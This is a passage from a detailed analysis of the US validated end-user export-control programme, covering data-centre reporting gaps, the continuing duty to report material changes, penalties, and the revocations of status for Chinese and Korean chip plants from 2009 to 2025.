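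BIS did not require anyone outside the company to confirm what customers were doing. The operator could measure how many chips a customer used and for how long, but it usually had to take the customer's word for the purpose. BIS also set no standard for describing that purpose. It rejects "research" as an end use on a licence application, but 748.15 did not stop a data centre from writing "AI research" beside a customer's name. A more useful entry would have given the number of chips, the duration and the kind of work, for example "1,200 chips for 90 days, training a speech-recognition model". Officials could have compared those figures with the logs.

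The timing left another gap, because the report had to cover six months but list "current" customers, which an operator could read as its customers on the last day of the period. Suppose a company rented 2,000 H100 chips from 10 January to 10 April and then closed its account. It might never appear on a list. Running at a third of their peak speed, those chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, roughly sixteen times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. A customer could therefore train a substantial model between two reports. The operator also had to tell BIS promptly about material changes, but it might not have considered one customer's arrival and departure material.

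### How much work the paperwork takes

The official estimates of the burden are implausibly low. In 2007, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected 25 VEU requests a year and estimated that each would take 30 minutes, including reporting and recordkeeping, or about 13 hours a year for all the companies together. It estimated 70 minutes for an ordinary licence application. By these figures, a company could apply for VEU status and comply with the programme in less than half the time needed to apply for one licence.

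The same filing allowed a licensing officer 45 minutes to review a VEU request, equal to the time for a licence application, though BIS later described the VEU review as much more rigorous. The figure probably left out other agencies' work, but it also suggests that nobody tried to estimate the real cost.

BIS's October 2024 estimate was no better. It comes to about five hours in total for the ten data-centre applications BIS expected, and it includes no separate figure for the half-yearly reports.

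By a rough calculation, the reports might have taken an operator 160 hours a year. Suppose an operator has 200 customers and needs 15 minutes to describe each one's use, which takes 50 hours. Checking the inventory and having a lawyer read the report takes another 30 hours, so each of the two reports a year takes 80 hours. At 70 minutes each, 137 licence applications would take as long as the two reports. An operator that places a few large orders a year would therefore spend more staff time on reports than its suppliers would save on licences. Its main gain would be faster and more certain delivery, and most of the time saved on applications would be the exporters'.

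Lawyers who commented in 2024 thought the exchange could still be worthwhile. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024) advised operators and suppliers to have a comprehensive compliance plan that included the reports. It saw "significant hurdles" in the application process but also a significant commercial advantage in avoiding individual licences. In Capacity's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?* (2024), Andrew Lipman, a partner at the law firm Morgan Lewis, called the change "welcome news" for operators that carefully followed the rules. Both commented within two weeks of the rule taking effect, before any report was due, so they were only predicting the burden.

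## Why submitted information counts as a continuing representation

Half-yearly reports left months in which BIS received no information from a data centre, and factories with General VEU status may not have to file scheduled reports at all. BIS covered these gaps with a duty to report changes as they happen. Under 15 CFR 748.15(a)(5), BIS treats the information in a VEU request as "continuing representations of existing facts or circumstances", meaning statements that count as repeated for as long as officials rely on them. The regulation therefore requires prompt reporting of "any material or substantive change relating to the authorization", both while the committee is considering the request and after it has approved the company.

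Suppose a chipmaker truthfully writes in its application that no military organisation owns any of its shares. Two years after approval, a state-owned arms company buys 20% of them. Under (a)(5), the old answer still counts as the chipmaker's present answer, even though the chipmaker is not asked the question again. The answer is therefore wrong from the time of the purchase until the chipmaker corrects it.

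The clause is older than the data-centre branch. The same wording appeared in section 748.15(a)(4) of the regulation when the programme covered only China and India (BIS, 2011). The clause therefore very probably still binds companies with General VEU status, even though BIS removed the data-centre branch in November 2026.

### The rule for every statement to BIS

BIS also has a general rule of this kind in section 764.2(g)(2) of *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, part 764 of the EAR. It applies to all "representations, statements, and certifications made by any person", including those in licence applications, export filings and VEU requests. Anyone who has made such a statement must notify BIS in writing if a material fact or intention changes. The duty begins as soon as the person receives information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know of the change.

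The VEU clause covers some changes that this general rule does not, because it applies to any material change relating to the authorisation. The general rule applies to changes from what someone "previously represented", so a company that never made a statement on a subject has nothing to correct. Under the VEU clause, if a host government passes a law that forbids companies to admit foreign inspectors, an approved company should report it even if its application never mentioned local law.

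The general rule is also broader in some respects. It covers intentions, while the VEU clause refers to existing facts or circumstances. If an operator told the committee that it intended to rent 1,500 chips to a bank and then decided to rent them to resellers, it should report that change of intention under the general rule. The general rule also covers changes that "may occur in the future", such as a takeover that the parties have signed but not completed.

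BIS does not state in (a)(5) who must report, which matters because an exporter can apply on the end-user's behalf. Under the general rule, people answer for their own statements, so the exporter that submitted the application and the end-user that signed the accompanying letter would both have to correct their statements. An exporter that has lost touch with the buyer would probably receive no new information to report.

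The VEU clause is probably most useful as a warning. A data-centre operator in Kenya that has never dealt with BIS is unlikely to have read part 764, but it has to read 748.15 to apply.

### A similar duty that ends with the decision

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US broadcasters and other users of the radio spectrum, has a similar rule, but its duty ends earlier. Under 47 CFR 1.65, as FindLaw reproduces it, applicants are responsible for the "continuing accuracy and completeness of information furnished in a pending application". An application is pending from the time the FCC accepts it until neither the FCC nor a court can reconsider the result.

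| | VEU clause, 748.15(a)(5) | General BIS rule, 764.2(g)(2) | FCC rule, 47 CFR 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information covered | A VEU request | Any statement or certification | A pending application |
| Change that counts | A material or substantive change relating to the authorisation | A change of material fact or intention | A significant inaccuracy, or another substantial change that may affect the decision |
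| Deadline | Promptly | Immediately | As promptly as possible, and within 30 days unless there is good cause |
| End of the duty | Continues after approval, with no stated end | No stated end | When the decision is final |

The FCC's rule is meant to keep the file accurate for a single decision. Broadcasters later apply to renew their licences, when the FCC can ask questions again. Between renewals, the rule requires them to report once a year any adverse findings by courts or agencies that bear on their character. A VEU approval has no such renewal, and suppliers can keep shipping under it for years. If BIS had copied the FCC's rule, a company could have changed owners the day after its approval became final without having to report it.

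The FCC's rule does have the advantage of a clear deadline. BIS could have kept its continuing duty and still set a 30-day limit, as it did in the AI Diffusion Rule for reports of stolen or missing chips.

The general BIS rule also has no end date. Read literally, it would require a company whose application BIS refused in 2025 to report a new shareholder in 2035. The word "material" probably prevents this, since a change can hardly be material if no decision or shipment depends on the old statement. By the same reasoning, the removal of the data-centre branch probably released applicants from most updates about their customers, though their statements about chips already received under the authorisation may still matter.

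### How silence becomes a violation

The duty allows BIS to penalise a company for an answer that was true when the company gave it. The argument has five steps:

1. An operator truthfully tells BIS that none of its customers has a Chinese parent company.
2. BIS approves the operator, and the statement remains in effect.
3. A Chinese company buys one of the customers. The statement is now untrue, although the operator has done nothing.
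4. The operator receives information from which a prudent person would recognise the change.
5. The operator does not tell BIS, and so breaks the rule.

The most direct charge BIS could then bring is a breach of the duty to notify in 764.2(g)(2). It could also charge a failure to comply with a reporting requirement, under 764.2(i), or a failure to do something that the EAR requires, under 764.2(a). Misrepresentation or concealment under 764.2(g)(1) is harder to prove from silence alone, but much easier if the operator later files a report that repeats the old fact.

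To prove that the operator lied in its application, BIS would need evidence of what the operator's staff knew when they signed, perhaps years earlier and in another country. To prove a failure to notify, BIS needs to show what the operator originally stated, what changed, when that information reached the operator, and that the operator sent no notice. BIS's own files contain the original statement and would contain any notice, and a company register will often show a change of owner. BIS may have to use the operator's emails to establish when the information reached it.

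The violation is complete when the company fails to report the change, even if the customer's new owner never uses the machines. BIS does not have to prove that a chip left the building or that a prohibited user logged in. Nor does it have to prove intent in a civil case, but prosecutors in a criminal case must prove that the violation was wilful, so a company that forgot to write to BIS should face only civil action.

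In 2006, a commenter on the proposed validated end-user (VEU) programme asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to delete a reference to "other actions" it might take, besides removal from the list, against companies that broke the VEU rules. BIS replied in its final rule of June 2007 that conduct under the programme that violated the regulations could be grounds for enforcement action. A company that fails to report a change therefore risks enforcement action as well as removal from the list.

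A company charged with making a false statement could reasonably object that BIS is punishing it for a fiction, because nobody actually repeated the statement. The objection is weak against a charge of failing to notify, because the rule separately requires the company to send a notice. Treating the statement as continuing mainly prevents the company from arguing that its answer described only the day it signed.

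### Cases without a diverted shipment

Several BIS cases support parts of this argument, but each involved a false statement or a failure to keep a record. None involved a company that merely stayed silent after a true statement went out of date.

BIS's *Manoj Bhayana, Respondent; Final Decision and Order* (2011) concerned a mill certificate, a document stating a material's specifications, for an export of graphite rods. In September 2004, Bhayana, a sales representative, emailed a BIS agent that the supplier had provided the certificate and that he knew nothing about its origin. In November he again gave agents copies of it, with a signed statement that its specifications matched the goods. According to the decision, he had helped forge it. BIS imposed a two-year denial order restricting his part in exports under the EAR, although Export Law Blog noted that the export had not needed a licence.

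The FLIR Systems case is closer to a VEU application because the company made its statements to get a favourable decision. In April 2013, FLIR, an American maker of thermal cameras, asked for a ruling that a new infrared sensor fell under the EAR rather than the State Department's rules for military goods. Officials worried that someone could adapt the sensor and divert it. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Audits, Penalties Imposed for Export Violations*, FLIR repeatedly replied that it had developed an anti-tamper system, although it never succeeded in developing one.

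BIS (2021) announced a $307,922 settlement with FLIR and called the violation "egregious", even though the company had disclosed it voluntarily. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Fine for Misrepresentations Made in CJ Request* (2021) pointed out that a company can violate the EAR without physically exporting anything.

BIS quoted the rule that statements continue in effect in its case document, but it may not have needed the rule, since FLIR's claim to have developed the system was apparently wrong from the start. The rule would have mattered more if FLIR had truthfully said it was working on the system and had later abandoned the work. FLIR settled, so the case did not test how far the rule reaches.

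Another case involved a document much like the certificate that a supplier needs before its first VEU shipment. An American exporter used a licence exception that required a signed statement from the buyer in advance. When BIS asked for a copy, the exporter had none and advised its overseas customer to back-date one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Fraudulent Docs Yield Penalty for Exporter*. The exporter settled for $439,992, but the settlement also covered unlicensed exports of military aircraft parts to Malaysia and South Korea, so the sum does not show how seriously BIS took the document alone.

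BIS can also act over missing records when little money is at stake. In February 2026, FLIR's successor, Teledyne FLIR, agreed to pay $1 million over 19 alleged violations between 2017 and 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026). One involved a camera worth about $1,000, which a European subsidiary had sent to Shanghai under a licence that allowed demonstrations but required a record of the date, place, recipients and serial number for each one. JD Supra's *BIS Fines Thermal Camera Exporter $1 Million for China Export Violations* reports that BIS cited the failure to keep these records. The settlement also covered much larger problems, including unlicensed exports.

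### Which changes are material

BIS does not define "material" or "substantive" in 748.15. American courts generally treat a false statement as material if it could influence the decision of the official who receives it. For a validated end-user, the committee makes that decision, so the company can ask whether the change would have mattered under the factors in 748.15(a)(3). The questions in Supplement No. 8 also help, because they show what officials wanted to know.

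Applying this test to a data centre with 10,000 chips would probably give these answers:

| Change | Material? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys a customer that rents 2,000 chips | Yes | Officials examined customers to judge the risk of misuse |
| A Chinese company buys 30% of the operator | Yes | The application had to describe the operator's owners |
| The operator stops checking the identity of new tenants | Yes | The checks were part of its security plan |
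| The operator hires a different firm of guards, with the same access rules | Probably not | The level of security is unchanged |
| A university that rents 40 chips starts a new research project | Probably not | The user and the kind of use are the same |
| The operator installs 9,500 chips when it had forecast 7,000 | Unclear | A forecast is not an existing fact, but officials care about the amount of computing power |

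When in doubt, an operator would usually be wise to report a change. If 5% of its 300 customers changed owners each year, it would send about 15 ownership notices a year. But if it also reported every change in how customers used the chips, it might send hundreds of notices, and officials could easily overlook the one about a Chinese takeover.

The general rule is stricter about false statements than about silence. Export Law Blog's *Exporter CEO Fined $52k for Alleged Misrepresentations to BIS Agents* noted that 764.2(g) forbids concealing only "material" facts but forbids any false statement to investigators, so in theory BIS could fine someone for a trivial one. The duty to notify also covers only material changes. An operator therefore breaks no rule by not reporting a customer's trivial change of address, but it may break one by copying the old address into its next report.

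### What the company must have known

The general rule uses an objective test, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying that none of its staff understood a letter's importance if a prudent person would have. But the company must have received some information. If a customer hides its new owner, an honest operator is not in breach until a sign of the change reaches it.

The VEU clause has no knowledge test. Read literally, it would cover a change that the operator could not have discovered, but nobody can promptly report a change they do not know about. BIS would probably apply the prudent-person test here too.

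This gives operators an incentive not to check their customers, because they would then have less to report. The application reduced that incentive for cloud providers by requiring them to describe how they would verify tenants' identities. An operator that dropped those checks would have to report a material change to its security plan. Searching company registers for 300 customers every month, at five minutes each, would take 25 hours a month.

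The standard of prudence also rises as BIS explains its rules. In June 2026, BIS confirmed that its chip controls apply according to where a buyer is headquartered, even if it operates elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers. This advice would make it harder for a supplier to argue that a prudent person would have checked only the invoice address.

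Suppliers must also consider what they know about a validated end-user. Some 2006 commenters asked whether the EAR's usual knowledge standard applied to the programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it did, and that section 764.2(e) forbids anyone who knows of a violation connected with an item from dealing in that item in certain ways.

A supplier that learns of a buyer's violation need not report it, because under section 764.4 a person only "may" do so. But it cannot lawfully keep servicing an item it knows the buyer obtained in violation of the rules. It must also correct any statements it made about the buyer in the original VEU request.

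### A customer changes hands on 10 March

BIS has never said how many days "promptly" means. In the example below, a data centre under the October 2024 rules has a customer in Singapore that rents 2,000 H100 chips.

| Date | Event | Days after the purchase |
|---|---|---:|
| 10 March | A company in Shenzhen completes its purchase of the customer | 0 |
| 20 March | The customer sends the operator new billing details that name the parent company | 10 |
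| 24 March | The operator confirms the change and writes to BIS | 14 |
| 30 June | The reporting period ends | 112 |
| 15 July | The operator's half-yearly report is due | 127 |

The duty begins on 20 March, unless the operator had already heard about the purchase. Four days is a reasonable time to confirm such an important fact, and the operator can send a short notice first and the details later. An operator that waited for its scheduled report would tell BIS 117 days after receiving the billing details, almost four times the FCC's 30-day limit. BIS could hardly accept that as prompt.

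Even the scheduled report might not reveal the purchase, because it did not have to list the customers' owners. Without a notice on 24 March, BIS might learn of the new owner only through an inspection, a tip or its own research.

The delay also depends on the purchase date. A change of owner on 30 June happens 15 days before the report covering it is due, but one on 1 July happens 198 days before. If purchases are spread evenly over the year, the average delay is about 106 days, or three and a half months.

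In the example, there are 113 days between the notice and the scheduled report. If all 2,000 chips ran continuously, the customer would use about 5.4 million chip-hours in that time. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would pay the operator about $10.8 million, which gives a dishonest operator a reason to say nothing.

Buyers often announce a takeover before they complete it. If the Shenzhen company had announced the deal on 1 February and the operator had read about it that day, the general rule would have required notice then, 37 days before the purchase. BIS would have had time to ask about the new owner before it took control. The VEU clause alone might not have required that notice, because ownership had not yet changed on 1 February.

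Notifying BIS does not make the customer's continued use lawful. If the operator's approval letter barred it from supplying large amounts of computing power to companies with Chinese parents, the operator would have to cut off the customer as well as notify BIS.

Since November 2026, BIS has required a licence if a foreign data centre starts to supply significant computing power to a company with a Chinese parent after the chips have arrived. The customer's 2,000 chips provide 31.7 million TPP, well above the 12 million limit, so the same purchase would now require the operator to get a licence, whereas under the VEU clause it had to report the change. According to the National Law Review, exporters must warn their buyers about this requirement in advance.

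A company may also discover a change late, for instance when the billing department finds the letter of 20 March in June. It should then notify BIS at once and consider a voluntary self-disclosure to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement. Under part 764, BIS treats a disclosure as a reason for a lighter penalty, but only if it arrives before officials have learned of the violation from another source and started an inquiry. After the initial disclosure, the company has 180 days to send a full account. If a company discovers a significant violation and deliberately hides it, BIS counts that against the company.

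### How long BIS has to act

The general federal time limit for civil penalties is five years from the date when the claim "first accrued" (28 U.S.C. 2462). In 2024, Congress extended the limit to ten years for violations of the emergency-powers law behind most US sanctions. BIS issues its chip controls mainly under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the five-year limit probably still applies to them.

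In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that this five-year period starts when a fraud takes place, even if the agency discovers it later. If a court applied the same approach to a failure to notify, the period would start when the company should have notified the agency. An operator that failed to report a change due on 1 April 2025 could no longer face a civil penalty for that failure after 1 April 2030.

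BIS could reply that the company's duty to notify it continues until the company does so, so the five-year period would not have started. The words "continuing in effect" in 764.2(g)(2) give this argument some support. But they describe the company's original statement, and a court might decide that a failure to correct it happens only once. Any later report that repeated the outdated fact would be a new false statement with its own five-year period, so regular reporting can extend the time BIS has to act.

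BIS has settled cases over older conduct. FLIR made its request in 2013 and settled in 2021, and the earliest violations in the Teledyne FLIR case dated from 2017, more than eight years before the settlement. Companies can agree to pause the limitations period, and under part 764 the director of the Office of Export Enforcement can require such an agreement from a company that wants more than 180 days to complete its disclosure. Both companies disclosed their violations voluntarily, so they may have made such agreements.

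### Reaching a company abroad

BIS starts an administrative case with a charging letter describing the alleged violation, the possible sanctions and the consequences of not answering. It can send the letter to a company abroad, and if the company doesn't answer, BIS can ask for a default decision. Collecting a fine is harder because foreign courts are generally unwilling to enforce another country's penalties.

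BIS therefore relies mostly on the company's need for future supplies. It can issue an order denying the company access to goods subject to the EAR, and suppliers that ignore the order also commit a violation. An operator with 10,000 AI chips needs spare parts, repairs and eventually replacements, so it may fear losing its suppliers more than a fine. The threat is much weaker against a company that already has all the equipment it needs, or one that its owners plan to close.

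Commenters warned in 2006 that some Chinese companies would refuse to submit to US jurisdiction because they might face penalties under Chinese law. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered in the 2007 rule that Chinese buyers of licensed goods already had to keep records and obey licence conditions, so the programme would add little to their obligations. It did not explain what a company should do if Chinese law forbade it to comply.

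The duty to report changes makes that question harder, because the company must send a foreign agency information about its owners and business without waiting for a request. China's Data Security Law (2021) forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether this ban covers a notice to BIS. A company that waited for approval to be safe might miss the deadline for prompt notice.

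The duty deters a dishonest company only if it thinks BIS is likely enough to find out. Suppose losing its suppliers would cost the operator in the March example $200 million, while keeping quiet until 15 July would bring in $10.8 million from the customer. Silence would then pay if the chance of discovery were below about 5.4%. The chance is probably higher than that for a takeover recorded in a public company register, but it could easily be lower for a Chinese company that rents chips through a reseller.

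## How an authorisation is suspended or revoked, and what has happened since 2007

A company that hides a new owner from BIS risks a fine and the loss of its VEU status. It can also lose the status without breaking any rule. When BIS has explained why it took a company or site off its list, it has cited a change at the company or in US policy. It does not appear to have ever publicly cited a breach of the programme's rules.

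### How a company loses its status

Under 15 CFR 748.15(a)(4), BIS can revise, suspend or revoke an approval "entirely or in part", so it can withdraw approval for one item, one building or the whole company. BIS has set no test for any of these steps. The End-User Review Committee can remove a company by majority vote without finding that the company did anything wrong.

The company has few procedural rights. BIS's rules of procedure for the committee do not require it to warn the company, give reasons or hear the company's side. BIS then publishes the shortened list as a final rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS to do this without inviting comments and exempts its decisions from the ordinary statutory route to review in the federal courts. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but that would be slow and hard to win.

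### Fines, prosecution and blacklists

The 2018 Act also sets the penalties for violating the EAR. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Commerce Department adjusts the fixed sum for inflation and set it at $374,474 in January 2025. For a wilful violation, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and imprison an individual for up to 20 years. BIS can also bar violators from taking part in exports, for up to ten years after a conviction.

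The civil penalty depends heavily on whether goods were transferred. If a data centre illegally sold 64 chips at $30,000 each, the transaction would be worth $1.92 million and the maximum penalty would be twice that, $3.84 million. A failure to report a customer's new owner may have no transaction value to double, which would leave a maximum of $374,474 per violation. In the earlier example of a Singapore customer with a new Chinese parent, the operator could earn $10.8 million by not reporting the change, about 29 times that maximum. BIS could charge several violations, but fines alone would probably not deter that operator.

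Settlements can be well below the maximum penalty. Teledyne FLIR paid $1 million to settle 19 violations alleged by BIS, for which the maximum was at least $7.1 million at the 2025 rate.

BIS can also restrict a company's supplies through its public lists. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), the committee must have reasonable cause to believe, from "specific and articulable facts", that a company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, before adding it to the Entity List. For most of the companies it added in that rule, BIS required a licence for everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods such as American office printers, and presumed that it would refuse applications.

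Losing VEU status is much milder, because the company can still get licences under the usual policy for its country. The Unverified List falls between the two. A company on it cannot use licence exceptions but would probably keep its VEU status until the committee voted separately to end it.

| Measure | Who decides | What they must find | The company's chance to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of VEU status | The committee, by majority | Nothing specified | None required |
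| Unverified List | BIS | BIS could not complete a check | After listing |
| Entity List | The committee, by majority | Reasonable cause, from specific facts | After listing |
| Civil penalty | A senior Commerce official, unless the case settles | A violation | A charging letter and a hearing |
| Criminal penalty | A federal court | A wilful violation | A trial |

The company therefore has more protection against a small fine than against losing its status, which could cost a chip factory far more.

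### Goods already delivered

Revocation stops new licence-free shipments, but the company keeps the goods it has. BIS has no practical way to retrieve an etching machine from a factory in Xi'an, so it relies on the conditions it set when it approved the company. Under 748.15(h), those conditions end only in certain circumstances. For example, if a factory may use a machine only for civilian chips above a certain size, that limit still applies after revocation unless one of those circumstances is met.

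| Event | Effect on the conditions |
|---|---|
| BIS drops the licence requirement for that machine in China | They end |
| The machine becomes eligible for a licence exception | The terms of the exception apply instead |
| The factory loses its VEU status | They very probably continue |
| The factory wants to sell the machine | The sale needs BIS's authorisation |

Paragraph (h) does not list loss of validated end-user status among the events that end a condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this reading when it suspended two approvals in *Authorization Validated End-User* (2009), saying that all earlier conditions would continue to apply, including those in the companies' confidential approval letters. BIS did not repeat this in its 2025 rule.

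It would be odd if revocation ended the conditions, because a company that broke them would be free of them as soon as BIS revoked its authorisation.

BIS has treated goods in transit differently each time. In December 2009 the suspensions took effect the day they were published, but suppliers had two weeks to complete shipments already on a dock or on their way. In December 2024 the removals took effect three days before they were published, and BIS gave goods en route a month. In 2025 it gave 120 days' notice and no extra time for shipments in transit.

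Losing the status affects a factory mainly through maintenance. Its machines keep running at first, but controlled spare parts, software and replacement tools then need licences.

### From the first approvals to 2013

After the first five approvals in China, BIS approved GE India in July 2009 to receive certain metal alloys and turbine-engine technology at sites in Bangalore.

The first companies lost their status in December 2009, when BIS suspended Aviza Technology China, a chip equipment maker that had held its status for less than eight months, and GE India's GE Fanuc factory, which had held it for less than six. BIS cited "material changes at the companies" and said that neither had engaged in prohibited activities. It did not describe the changes, but both approvals had probably depended on ownership that was about to end. Aviza's American parent had filed for bankruptcy that June,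 and GE and Fanuc had announced in August that they would dissolve their joint venture.

This suspension was partial because the rest of GE India kept its status. BIS carried out both suspensions by deleting the entries from its list, so a reader of the list cannot tell a suspension from a permanent removal.

When BIS removed a factory called Cension from the approved sites of SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, it cited a material change at SMIC and again said that nobody had done anything prohibited. In 2013, BIS's *Addition, Removals, and Revisions to the List of Validated End-Users* removed Shanghai Hua Hong NEC and Grace Semiconductor, which had merged, and added the company they had formed, HHGrace.

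The five companies of 2007 have since fared very differently.

| Company approved in 2007 | Position by February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Applied Materials China | Still approved |
| BHA Aerocomposite Parts | Still approved, as Boeing Tianjin Composites |
| Shanghai Hua Hong NEC | Merged into HHGrace, which BIS removed in December 2024 |
| SMIC | Off the list, and on the Entity List since December 2020 |
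| National Semiconductor | Off the list; Texas Instruments bought the company in 2011 |

SMIC's case comes closest to being about a company's own conduct. In the December 2024 Federal Register rule, BIS said that SMIC and several related companies had taken part in activities contrary to US interests, and it tightened its licensing policy for them. It did not say that SMIC had misused anything it received as a validated end-user. The Entity List decision came thirteen years after SMIC's approval, so the case is weak evidence that officials misjudged the company in 2007.

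By contrast, BHA was still an approved company more than 17 years after the Wisconsin Project objected to its Chinese state-owned shareholder.

### Wider approvals for Samsung and SK Hynix in 2023

Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes NAND memory chips, which store data in phones and solid-state drives, and SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi makes DRAM chips, the working memory of computers. Like other validated end-users, both originally had approval for specified items only.

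In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed broad controls on chipmaking in China that would have covered both plants, and it gave the two companies one-year authorisations to keep operating. On 17 October 2023 it widened their VEU entries instead. According to the list on the BIS website, each plant could now receive everything subject to the EAR that it needed for its type of memory. The main exception was extreme ultraviolet equipment, which prints the finest circuits.

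BIS also excluded the two plants from two other restrictions. One requires a licence even for uncontrolled goods if the exporter knows they are for certain kinds of chip production in China. The other limits the support that Americans, such as visiting service engineers, can give to such production. A plant that lost its place on the list would lose these exclusions too.

In this policy decision, BIS in effect used a programme for pre-approved buyers to exempt two allied companies from a new control. The South Korean presidential office had announced the decision on 9 October and presented it as settling the companies' biggest trade problem.

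### Three Chinese companies leave in December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the chipmakers CSMC and HHGrace, along with Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), from its list of validated end-users on 2 December 2024. CSMC had held its status since January 2011, according to BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the List of Validated End-Users* (2011). BIS had added an item to AMEC's approval in October 2015.

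BIS said only that the committee had decided on the removals and that AMEC had also asked to leave. It did not say why AMEC asked, or whether the request came before the committee considered the removals.

The context suggests that BIS acted for policy reasons. In the same rule, it added 140 organisations to the Entity List. In a companion rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS said that it wanted to counter China's efforts to build a self-sufficient chip industry, including its own equipment makers. AMEC is one of those equipment makers, so an arrangement that eased its supply of American parts no longer fitted the policy. None of the three companies was among the 140, which suggests that BIS was ending a privilege and did not consider them as serious a threat as the organisations it listed.

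### The 2025 revocations

On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that Samsung's Xi'an plant, SK Hynix's Wuxi plant and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) would lose their status on 31 December. BIS published the formal rule on 2 September and gave no reason in it beyond the committee's decision.

In its press release *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the 2023 expansion had created a "Biden-era loophole", because no American-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, referred to loopholes that put US companies at a competitive disadvantage. BIS did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the rules.

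The explanation fits Samsung and SK Hynix better than it fits Dalian. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the Dalian plant in *Addition and Revision to the List of Validated End-Users* (2013), when Intel owned it. In February 2025 the plant's entry still listed specific items, and BIS had not given it the broad approval of 2023.

Dalian also shows that the public list can lag behind changes in ownership. SK Hynix bought the plant in stages. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories* dates the acquisition of Intel's NAND business to 2021, while the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* dates the purchase of the plant to 2025. Through those years the plant stayed on the list under Intel's name. BIS may have reviewed the sale privately, but in 2009 it had suspended a site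 because of changes at the company.

A fourth plant, TSMC's factory in Nanjing, was not in the rule, but ArentFox Schiff reports that TSMC said it would lose its status on the same date. The plant is not on the February 2025 list, although under 748.15 only listed companies can receive goods as validated end-users. The list was therefore not a complete guide to who had this kind of permission, and the published documents do not show what legal form TSMC's approval took.

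China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the revocations, according to Nenni's *China condemns US move to revoke semiconductor waivers*. South Korea's industry ministry said it would keep talking to Washington to limit the effect on South Korean companies.

BIS estimated that the removals, which affected three factories, would add 1,000 licence applications a year, about 3% of the roughly 30,500 it processed in 2025. It had estimated 200 for the whole December 2024 rule, including all 140 Entity List additions.

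### One year at a time

BIS gave the former validated end-users 120 days to obtain licences. It said it intended to grant licences for running their existing factories, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology.

An annual licence replaced the authorisation. TSMC said that Nanjing's licence covered US-controlled items "without the need for individual vendor licenses", according to a Tom's Hardware report reposted by SoylentNews, which adds that Samsung and SK Hynix also received licences. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* says that officials approve every shipment under the new system. TSMC's account is more reliable, at least for its own licence. If the Korean licences work the same way, most of the 1,000 extra applications may never have been filed.

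On paper, an annual licence for a whole site does much of what VEU status did, since suppliers can ship without applying separately. The main difference is that a validated end-user kept its status until the committee voted to remove it, whereas an annual licence expires unless BIS renews it. Samsung and SK Hynix faced a similar expiry under the one-year authorisations of 2022.

Both companies declined to comment on the licences, according to Techzine. They have continued to invest in China. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Samsung put 465.4 billion won (about $334 million) into Xi'an in 2025, 68% more than in 2024. SK Hynix put 581 billion won into Wuxi, about double the previous year's amount, and 440.6 billion into Dalian. A senior SK Hynix executive told the newspaper that the company had no plans to scale back in China.

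Samsung and SK Hynix would find these plants hard to give up, because Xi'an makes 40% of Samsung's NAND and Wuxi makes 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM. Demand from AI data centres has also raised the price of older kinds of memory, which probably explains the investment better than any confidence in the licences.

Some of the spending is hard to reconcile with BIS's stated policy. A second factory at Dalian is due to start production in 2027 and raise the site's capacity by about half. Public reports do not show whether BIS has been more generous than it said it would be or SK Hynix is equipping the factory with tools that need no US licence.

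Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools*, relays a report that the two companies began testing etching equipment from the Chinese toolmaker AMEC about two years earlier, for possible use in China. TechNode's *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly evaluate Chinese AMEC tools for China fabs* (2026) also describes the evaluation. If the date is right, the tests began around the middle of 2024, a year before the revocations, so the loss of VEU status did not prompt them, though it did give the companies another reason to continue. American toolmakers could then lose sales to AMEC, which BIS itself once approved to receive parts without a licence.

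The companies need new licences each year, and neither they nor BIS appear to have announced a decision for 2027. Even so, Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, while access to Western tools becomes less predictable.

### No data centre on the list

BIS does not appear to have approved any data centre as a validated end-user. The February 2025 list contains eight companies, seven in China and one in India, with every entry labelled "General". The data-centre branch had been open for four months by then, long enough for officials to have decided an early application.

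BIS probably granted no later approval, because it would have had to announce it in the Federal Register and no such notice is known. By May 2025 it had also withdrawn its support for the rewritten data-centre requirements. It is unclear whether anyone applied, because BIS does not publish applications or refusals.

The conditions, reports and inspections designed for data centres were therefore never publicly tested. When BIS removed the data-centre branch in November 2026, probably no chips had been delivered under it whose conditions needed settling.

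### Whether vetting is still worth it for a company

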